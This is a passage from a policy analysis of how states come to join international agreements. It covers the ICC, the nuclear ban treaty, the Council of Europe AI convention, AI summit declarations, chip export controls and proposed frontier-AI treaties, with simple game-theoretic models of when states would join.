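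The finding helps explain how the court could grow without the United States, because many countries depended more on its European members combined than on the United States. Supporters can also use it to choose early recruits, by counting the undecided governments that depend on each candidate. A regional trading centre may be more useful to recruit early than a larger country with few close partners. As with the estimates for the Montreal Protocol, shared causes may account for some of the effect.

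Simmons argues instead that governments join the court to bind themselves. A government emerging from a civil war may want its opponents to believe that it will not commit atrocities, and accepting the court's jurisdiction makes that promise more credible. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010), the published version of her study, finds that the states most exposed to prosecution and those least exposed joined most readily. Exposed states with strong domestic courts were more hesitant. A government that joins to bind itself needs no encouragement from its trading partners. Both explanations can be true for different countries, so a state's place in a network only partly predicts when it will ratify.

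### A second campaign against the court

The United States has sometimes helped the International Criminal Court without joining it. In March 2005, it let the Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur, Sudan, to the court's prosecutor. Congress later passed legislation allowing cooperation on Russian crimes in Ukraine, as International Business Times UK's *US Rejects International Criminal Court Authority Over Americans* (2026) notes. But the United States has never accepted the court's authority over its own citizens, so this help is poor evidence that the court's growth changed the US view of that authority.

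In July 2026, the Trump administration went further than Bush had and began urging members to leave the court. A State Department official said the campaign was aimed at countries that host American forces or benefit from American protection, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration launches effort to isolate International Criminal Court* (2026). These members could lose much more than training aid. Brussels Signal's *US steps up pressure on NATO allies over ICC* (2026) notes that every NATO member except the United States and Turkey belongs to the court, so nearly all of America's closest allies are exposed to this pressure.

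By September, five of the court's 125 members had announced within a year that they would leave. The American campaign can't have caused most of these decisions. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced theirs in September 2025 and deposited their notices between 18 and 24 June 2026, according to Amnesty International's *Burkina Faso/Mali/Niger* (2026). All three have military governments, which accused the court of selective justice.

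The evidence is much stronger for Chad. Boston 25 News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* reports that an American official asked Chad on 23 July to reconsider its membership, and that Chad announced four days later that it was leaving. Its foreign minister mentioned the call in his statement. Venezuela was the fifth country.

Hungary, by contrast, gave notice in June 2025 that it would leave the Rome Statute but decided in May 2026 to stay, about a week before its withdrawal would have taken effect (Erkul Dayanc 2026, *ICC assembly welcomes Hungary's decision to remain party to Rome Statute*). The one-year notice period gave it time to change course. Governments that gave notice in the summer of 2026 can still reverse their decisions too, so it is too early to judge the American campaign. The United States added sweeping new sanctions in October.

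### The nuclear weapons ban

Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went ahead without any nuclear-armed states. Among other things, the treaty bans its members from developing, testing, possessing or threatening to use nuclear weapons. A United Nations conference adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to one. Any 50 states had to ratify it before it could take effect, whereas the test ban still needs ratification by nine named countries.

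In October 2020, when 47 states had ratified, the Associated Press revealed that the United States had written to governments that had joined. It acknowledged their right to ratify but told them they had made a strategic mistake and should withdraw their ratifications. None withdrew, and Jamaica, Nauru and Honduras ratified within days. The treaty took effect in January 2021.

The low threshold left the United States with little leverage. Nearly 40 other states had signed but not ratified, and the treaty needed only three of them to ratify. To stop it, American diplomats would have had to keep almost all of these states from ratifying, or persuade several members to reverse decisions they had already defended at home.

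Membership has grown slowly since:

| Period | New members | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 to 21 June 2022 | 15 | 9 |
| To 20 February 2025 | 8 | 3 |
| To 4 December 2026 | 2 | 1 |

The figures for 2022 and 2025 come from CanIndia News' *Inaugural meeting of UN nuclear weapon ban treaty opens in Vienna* (2022) and the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty had 75 members when its first review conference closed in December 2026, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

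Most members of the ban had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so joining required few changes from them. This helped the treaty reach the 50 ratifications it needed, but it also meant that reaching that threshold did little to reduce the number of weapons. No state that relies on American nuclear protection through NATO has joined.

### Is membership the right measure?

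Supporters reply that a ban can work by changing what people think about nuclear weapons, regardless of which countries join. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in March 2025 that joining sends an important signal to other countries (*Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York*, The Astana Times, 2025). Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, claimed at the review conference that the ban had influenced the nuclear powers. The week before, Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had just expanded its compensation for test victims.

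The timing is suggestive, but both issues are older than the treaty. France first passed a compensation law in 2010, and British veterans had campaigned for decades. Parke's claim would be more convincing if ministers or legislators in either country had cited the treaty as a reason. Even then, this would show only that the treaty influenced help for victims, which a government can give while keeping all its weapons.

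If stigma were changing nuclear policy, we would expect the nuclear states to reduce their arsenals or rely on them less. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) cites the UN as saying that more than 12,000 warheads remain and that the total will probably grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The arsenals might be growing even faster without the ban, but there is no evidence of this in the record. Supporters can also argue that stigma takes decades to work. That may be true, but it would mean that the treaty's first six years are not evidence that stigma works.

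Allies of the nuclear states are a fairer test, because public opinion might move them sooner. Germany and Norway, both NATO members, sent observers to the treaty's first two meetings, in 2022 and 2023. Neither attended the third, in March 2025. By then, European governments had become more worried about Russia and less sure of American protection. As with the landmine convention, a greater fear of war seems to have outweighed the stigma.

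At the review conference, the members also called on the nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command and early warning systems. If a nuclear state did so, the treaty would not necessarily be the reason, because the United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and President Biden and President Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024.

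## How states have joined AI agreements and chip controls so far

Since 2023, most of the world's larger economies have endorsed at least one international text on AI, but very few have accepted legal duties in the process. Governments have joined in large numbers only texts that required little of them. The strictest international limits now in use are on the sale of AI chips and the machines that make them. These limits began with one government, which acted alone and then pressed its allies to follow.

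### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention commits parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets no limits on frontier AI development, but it is the first binding treaty about AI, so it shows how governments behave when they have an AI treaty to ratify.

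The Council of Europe adopted its AI treaty on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). It opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius that September, and ten signatories, including the United States, Britain and the EU, signed on the first day. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

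Only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May, 20 months after signing. In late October, the Dutch government's treaty database still listed 21 signatories and one ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

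The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed individually, so together they have supplied only one ratification. This is probably because the EU's AI Act already covers many of the same issues, and the EU generally makes treaties in its own name where it has common rules. At least three of the missing ratifications will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 member states, 15 of which have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Britain and Moldova.

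Once it has enough ratifications, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

Some websites say that the Council of Europe's AI convention is already in force. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) claimed that Britain, France and Norway had ratified it and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025, but France had not signed it. A Council of Europe leaflet makes the more defensible claim that the signatories include "all G7 members", which is true only if France, Germany and Italy count as having signed through the EU.

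### Why signatures did not lead to ratifications

No government is blocking the convention. Any three of the 15 member states that have signed could meet the membership condition by ratifying, and one more signatory would complete the five ratifications required. No state is under much pressure to act because none is pivotal in the way Russia was for the Kyoto Protocol.

Part of the delay comes from ordinary domestic procedure. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), which reports the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, mentions parliamentary votes, consultation between ministries and the preparation of new laws. Jimoh also argues that governments got much of what they wanted by signing, because they could say they supported the first binding AI treaty without having to change their laws straight away. He calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty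 that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a statement of values.

Governments may also be wary of what joining would involve. Once the convention is in force, its members will meet regularly to interpret it and monitor how each country applies it. Portfolio notes that this body would not be a court and could not impose penalties, but it could gradually develop shared expectations about national AI laws. Members from outside the Council of Europe must also contribute to the cost of monitoring, according to a Council of Europe notice.

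States gain little by joining the convention. It gives members no market access that outsiders lack, and the EU's companies already face stricter rules under the AI Act. States also face no deadline like those that hurried governments into joining the High Seas Treaty, because nobody has been able to schedule a first meeting at which latecomers would have no vote.

To make the text easier to accept, the negotiators required members to address the risks from private companies but let them choose how. The United States and several others had wanted the duties to cover only public bodies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main obligations to companies in full. The EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". The compromise probably helped to secure the American signature in September 2024, but ratification looks unlikely under President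 Trump, whose officials have rejected global governance of AI. If the United States does not ratify, the negotiators will have weakened the text partly for a state that did not join, although the same flexibility may have helped Canada and Japan to sign.

Two years is not an unusually long wait for a treaty, but many treaties need dozens of ratifications, and this one needs five.

It is also too early to tell whether the EU's ratification will lead others to join. Albania signed a month afterwards, but no state ratified in the next five months. Seven of the 15 Council members that have signed are candidates to join the EU and would have to adopt the AI Act before becoming members, which gives them a reason to ratify that has little to do with the convention itself. If several of them ratified in 2027, it would be hard to tell how much the EU's example had influenced them.

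### Declarations at the AI summits

Governments have been quicker to endorse political declarations. Four summits have produced the best-known ones:

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None among the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China |
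| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | None among the leading AI powers |

Britain wanted both the United States and China to join the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit. It published the text on the first day with every participant already listed, so no government had to go first. The participants warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks and cooperate on policy, but they did not agree to any limits.

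The ministers' statement in Seoul went a little further. Governments said they would work out the level at which a frontier system's risks would be severe without measures to reduce them, and would return to the subject at the next summit, in France. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not endorse the statement. Sixteen companies, including one from China, made separate voluntary promises to set such limits for their own systems.

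The Paris declaration did not set the risk levels that ministers had discussed in Seoul. France preferred to focus on economic opportunity, wider access to AI and its environmental costs. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The two governments declined to sign for nearly opposite reasons, so France could not have won both over just by weakening the text.

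Both countries rejoined in New Delhi, endorsing a declaration that stressed voluntary cooperation and spreading AI's benefits. The United States did so even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had just told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. An endorsement on those terms is very weak evidence of whether the United States would accept a treaty.

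Between the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits, the number of participants roughly tripled while attention to catastrophic risk shrank. The hosts may have given up substance in places to gain signatories, but France and India also had different priorities from Britain and would probably have changed the subject anyway. Such a trade-off also fits the Paris summit poorly, because two of the governments that had started the series did not sign its text even though it contained few commitments.

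### Declarations on military AI

Support for declarations on military AI has fallen. At the first summit on the subject, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China both declined.

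None of these texts was legally binding, but the later ones were more specific. The Spanish one covered topics such as testing, training and who is responsible for AI-enabled weapons. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves when their opponents may not. That explanation fits the fall in numbers, but a change of government in the United States and worse relations between America and Europe could also have caused some of it.

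The United States also wrote its own declaration on military AI, which it presented in The Hague. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The revised version, which more than 40 other governments had endorsed by November 2023, left that passage out. This is the clearest case of a specific commitment being dropped as a declaration gained endorsements, though the change may have had little effect because the United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise elsewhere. China and Russia have not endorsed either version.

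### How the United States recruited allies for chip controls

Chip controls followed a different sequence. On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. It acted before securing similar rules from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies were essential to the plan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make other equipment that chip factories need.

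The United States restricted exports first, which was costly for American makers of chipmaking equipment because they had to stop some sales while their foreign rivals could continue. The American, Japanese and Dutch governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's machines in September. Neither country's rules named China.

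Chinese chipmakers had time to buy equipment in the months in between. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML said it was filling old orders, which probably explains much of the increase, but customers who expected tighter rules also had good reason to buy early.

The United States had unusual leverage because it could regulate some foreign companies itself. It claims control over certain goods made abroad if they contain American parts or depend on American technology, as ASML's machines do. In October 2023, it used this power to require American licences for some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules still allowed. The Netherlands extended its own rules to those machines in September 2024, so ASML then applied for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American government. When the United States claimed control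 over more foreign equipment that December, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan.

Much as with the minimum tax, if a government refuses to adopt the rules, another government may exercise authority over its companies instead. The two allies probably had other reasons to join besides this leverage. Both rely on the United States for their defence, and both had their own worries about Chinese military technology. Because the deal is unpublished, it is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most.

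China retaliated on 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rules, by announcing that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would need licences. Joining the controls therefore had disadvantages for Japan and the Netherlands, as refusing did.

This coalition has no treaty. Dutch law applies to ASML and Japanese law to Tokyo Electron, and either government can change its rules without the others' consent.

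### Changes in American chip policy

So far, the United States has changed its chip policy more than its allies have changed theirs. In January 2025, President Biden issued a rule that would have sorted nearly every country into one of three groups, with different access to American AI chips. President Trump cancelled it that May, before companies had to comply. His administration blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to satisfy earlier limits, then allowed the sales a few months later. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

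According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November 2026. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own chip industry. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that President Trump told reporters he wanted to sell China only "older chips", but that China would make its own if it couldn't buy them.

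These reversals concerned chips, while the Dutch and Japanese rules mainly cover the machines that make chips, so the United States did not directly undercut its allies. But if Washington asks the Netherlands to restrict more of ASML's sales, a Dutch minister can now reply that American companies are selling China chips they could not sell before.

On 16 November 2026, the United States tightened its controls again to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. American law imposed the licence requirement on companies whether or not the five governments agreed, so it extended the controls without adding members to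 the coalition.

### What binds whom since September 2026

The new chip rule is the only one of this autumn's four main developments that has legal force:

| Development in 2026 | Who has agreed or must comply | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | The United States and China | No published treaty |
| White House accord, September | Six American companies | Voluntary |
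| Chip licence rule, November | Companies exporting advanced chips to the five countries | Binding under American law |
| Understanding on military AI, November | The United States and China, by the American account | No published text |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September, so it is an agreement with companies rather than between states. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Because the six companies signed together, none had to commit before the others. But no Chinese company signed, and a company that broke its promises would face embarrassment rather than a legal penalty. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments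 binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date. These deadlines will make it easier to see which companies keep their promises, but they do not make the promises enforceable.

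The United States and China held their first session of talks on AI shortly before President Xi visited Washington in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). During the visit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, exchange views, and set up a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue. Neither statement mentions any limit on AI development.

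On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new chip rule came six days later, and China opposed it. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so China did not make the talks depend on dropping the rule.

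After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. This is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It adds that American officials have not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the overall operation.

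Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported that he gave no details or date. The announcement is still a notable change, since Trump had dismissed the need for guardrails in September. The two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

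Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, at the end of the Miami summit. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to agree on common AI standards when they meet in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which draws on Politico's reporting. An unnamed official described the plan as something like a "coalition of the willing", although an accord of the whole G20 would need American and Chinese approval. Few people know what form the accord would take, and Britain will probably begin with private talks rather than announce a proposal in Miami.

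## Proposals for who should join a frontier AI agreement first

No government has yet accepted a treaty that limits the development of frontier AI, but researchers have drafted several. Most would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system. The drafts differ on which states should commit first, and therefore on what would persuade the rest to join.

| Who joins first | What would bring in the others | Closest past treaty |
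|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Their control of AI chips, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| A group of middle powers | Trade penalties that rise as an outsider's AI work becomes more dangerous | Landmine convention, with penalties added |
| States that meet a safety standard | Loss of AI trade with the states that already meet it | Montreal Protocol |

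### The United States and China first

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt, possibly for decades, to work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task.

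They start with the two leading countries because of how much time each would add. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The second member therefore makes the largest difference, and the two founders would have perhaps two years to bring in everyone else. These are rough estimates from 2025, and the time available would shrink if other countries narrowed the gap.

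Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Members would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored buildings. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because it would let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips.

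An Executive Council would govern the coalition, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body, which would run the inspections. In an emergency, this body could change the limits on training for up to 30 days, after which the change would need the Council's approval.

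States outside the coalition would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, because members would normally refuse to sell. Members could sell chips to one another fairly freely. MIRI also proposes other incentives to join, including access to the coalition's computing centres, technical help for poorer countries and bans on importing AI services from non-members.

The founders would also make joining cheaper for later members. MIRI notes that monitoring outsiders costs most at the start, when there are many of them and few members to share the work. Suppose there are ten states, monitoring each outsider costs 1, and members split the bill equally. Before this cost, membership is worth 2 more to each state than staying out. A third member would pay 7/3, or about 2.3, and lose by joining, but a fourth would pay 6/4, or 1.5, and gain. If the two founders paid the whole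 bill, the third state would also gain by joining. The draft comes close to this, because only the Council's members contribute to the regular budget.

### Six stages

Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which the two governments might get there:

1. Their leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries start to track chips.
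2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and warn each other before major training runs. Other countries begin to disclose information voluntarily.
3. They lead negotiations on binding limits and test the methods for verifying them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the halt to work on the dangers of superintelligence.
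6. They develop it safely.

The paper calls this sequence a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, although MIRI later wrote of its "recommended rollout phases". By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and, according to the United States, on human involvement in major military operations. Both agreements would fit the first two stages. Neither government has announced that it will warn the other about training runs. Such an announcement would be a much better sign that limits might follow.

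Other states do little in the first two stages, so by the time they join the negotiations, the two leaders will already have designed the reporting forms and begun developing inspection methods. This saves the later states work but leaves them less to negotiate.

### Whether other states would accept rule by two

Critics of a two-state deal can point to several clauses that would make it look illegitimate. The Council can amend the agreement by consensus, and its amendments take effect for all members. Others may suggest amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model in Paris would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A Dutch company that wanted to sell chipmaking machines to Japan would need the consent of both Council members.

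Scher and colleagues reply that the Council reflects who holds power over AI, and that a small body can react faster to a fast-changing technology. The Council could also admit more members, such as states with particular leverage over AI development. Under their proposal, it would invite all members to a review conference every three years.

The reply better explains why the two leaders would want this arrangement than why other states would ratify it. An amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify the amendment, whereas here a parliament would approve a text that two foreign governments could later rewrite. Leaving would also be hard, because a state must give twelve months' notice, three times as long as Finke proposes, and must export or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced ones before it leaves.

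States that control parts of the chip supply chain are best placed to demand changes. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as necessary participants, and the founders could offer the Netherlands a seat on the Council to persuade it to join. Including Taiwan is more difficult because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

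That treaty is also the closest precedent for the plan as a whole. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and most other countries joined a text that the two had largely settled. The treaty now has about 190 members. But France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never have. The nuclear treaty let its leading states keep their weapons, while the AI agreement would stop its founders as well as everyone else.

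For this reason, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) prefers a comparison with wartime alliances, such as the one between Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. In these cases, enemies cooperated at great expense. But Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, when neither government needed persuading that the threat was real. The essay acknowledges that critics could call the threat from AI unclear, but predicts that it will become clearer.

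### When a leading state gains by entering

Even a government that accepts the danger may prefer to race if it expects to win. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on chips that can prove how their owners have used them, model this choice for two rival powers. They give the value 1 to an agreement that both sides keep. Three other quantities matter:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
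- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both.
- P(W | D) is a state's chance of winning if it defects, which here means staying out and racing.

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state therefore gains by entering when:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and 10% for the risk of catastrophe. The left side is then 1.35 times the state's chance of winning, so the state should join if that chance is below 1/1.35, or 74%. Racing would be worth 0.81 to a state with a 60% chance, which does better by joining, and 1.08 to a leader with an 80% chance, which does better by staying out.

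They say that entering could still suit a leader with an 80% chance, given plausible values. That is true, but not with the values in their own example. If the risk of catastrophe were 20% instead of 10%, the leader would get 0.96 by racing and would enter. Above a risk of 1 − 1/U(W), which is a third here, no state should race even if it is certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality.)

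The trailing state can also offer concessions. In the example, it has a 20% chance of winning, so racing is worth only 0.27 to it, compared with 1 under an equal agreement. If it could transfer 0.1 to the leader, the leader would get 1.1 by joining the agreement and 1.08 by racing, while the trailing state would keep 0.9. Between the United States and China, such concessions might involve chips, market access or the terms of inspections.

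The model makes joining look somewhat easier than it is. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, most governments would rather lose to a rival than face extinction. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the leader would get about 1.13 by racing, and the weaker state would have to offer more. A larger problem is that neither government knows its real chances of winning. If each believes it has an 80% chance, both stay out, although at least one must be wrong.

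The same inequality determines whether members stay. If inspectors detect cheating quickly, the cheat's rival can start racing almost at once, so the cheat's chance of winning stays near 50% and racing is worth only about 0.68. But inspections encourage countries to join only if the two are roughly level at the time. Quick detection does not remove a long lead, so supporters of a deal between the two leading countries have a reason to seek it before either pulls far ahead.

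### Middle powers first

Other researchers doubt that the superpowers will start an agreement. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that neither the United States nor China needs to join at first. It argues that middle powers cannot win the race to superintelligence or stop it alone. Their usual option, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope that it will respect their independence after it wins.

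The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, no member would impose penalties, so governments could show one another that they were willing to act without yet making sacrifices or provoking a superpower. The thresholds are meant to be high enough for members to exert real pressure, but low enough to reach without a superpower's help.

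Members would accept inspections and limits on AI development like those in the MIRI draft. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing outsiders' AI services. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, the penalties would rise in steps that the treaty set in advance:

1. stricter export controls
2. sanctions on particular people and companies
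3. broad trade embargoes
4. complete economic isolation

All members would take each step together. An outsider would know which research would trigger which penalty, and it would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

The authors predict that a large enough coalition would change the superpowers' choices. Each could badly weaken its rival by joining, because the last country outside would face isolation from nearly everyone. The following numbers illustrate the idea, with higher numbers better for the superpower making the choice:

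| | Small coalition | Large coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Both superpowers stay out | 2 | 1 |
| It joins, its rival stays out | 0 | 3 |
| It stays out, its rival joins | 4 | 0 |
| Both join | 3 | 3 |

Whatever its rival does, each superpower is better off staying out of a small coalition and joining a large one. Once the coalition is large, it therefore no longer matters which superpower joins first.

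The prediction depends on the payoff of 3 in the second row, which holds only if isolation would stop or greatly slow the rival's AI programme. If isolation made the rival poorer but not slower, a superpower that joined alone would still lose the race, and its payoff would fall back to 0. Each superpower would then join only if it expected the other to join too, and both could stay outside even a very large coalition. The members' control of chipmaking equipment, much of it Dutch and Japanese, may therefore matter more than their share of world trade.

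### Pressure on one member at a time

A superpower can concentrate its retaliation on one member of a coalition at a time. Suppose the coalition has ten members, each gaining 2 from belonging, and the superpower can do 10 units of harm. If it spread the harm evenly, each member would lose 1 and still be better off staying. If it directed all the harm at one member, that member would end up with 2 − 10 = −8 and be better off leaving. The superpower could then turn to the next member. The threat alone might be enough, as it was when the United States won its exemption from the global minimum tax.

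One of the plan's authors has accepted that the first version did not deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 8, so the coalition would be threatening its own members almost as severely as the superpower was. Governments that foresaw this might never join. Compensation looks more promising. If the other nine members each paid the target 0.9, the target would have slightly more than it would get by leaving, and the others would still have 1.1 each. This works only if the members agree on the payments before the pressure begins.

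The other reply is that threats work less well on governments that are convinced of the danger. Leaders have little to gain from giving in if they believe that even a successful American superintelligence would end their country's independence. That is plausible, but a coalition with a fifth of the world's economy would probably include less convinced governments, and elections can replace the convinced ones.

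Many middle powers also have a separate goal of keeping up in AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that Europe, Japan and others are at high risk of falling too far behind to catch up, and proposes joint government purchasing to build up their own industries. A government that fears being left behind may be reluctant to cut itself off from the best American or Chinese systems.

China can also attract middle powers instead of threatening them. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The founders include Brazil, Russia and Serbia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Because China hosts the organization, members may hesitate to impose an embargo on the country, though signing does not show that they would side with China in a dispute over superintelligence.

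### Penalties when victory seems near

Economic penalties may also fail just when they are most needed. If American or Chinese leaders thought that they were two to five years from superintelligence, they might accept enormous losses for the chance of a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie's model can show how the necessary penalty grows. Keep the value of winning at 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and suppose that racing also brings a penalty from the coalition:

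| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing without a penalty | Penalty needed to make entry better |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.81 | None |
| 80% | 1.08 | More than 0.08 |
| 95% | 1.28 | More than 0.28 |

The penalty needed in the third row is more than three times the penalty needed in the second. A government close to success may also play down the danger. If the leader in the third row put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, the penalty would have to exceed 0.4, or 40% of everything the leader would gain from cooperation. The penalty also might not last, since a state that won a decisive advantage could force the coalition to lift its sanctions.

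The plan largely agrees. It says that diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if countries adopt the treaty early, but that even complete isolation may fail if they adopt it late. One author hopes that sanctions would at least slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. The plan would then depend on threatening nuclear-armed states with force, which few middle powers could do credibly.

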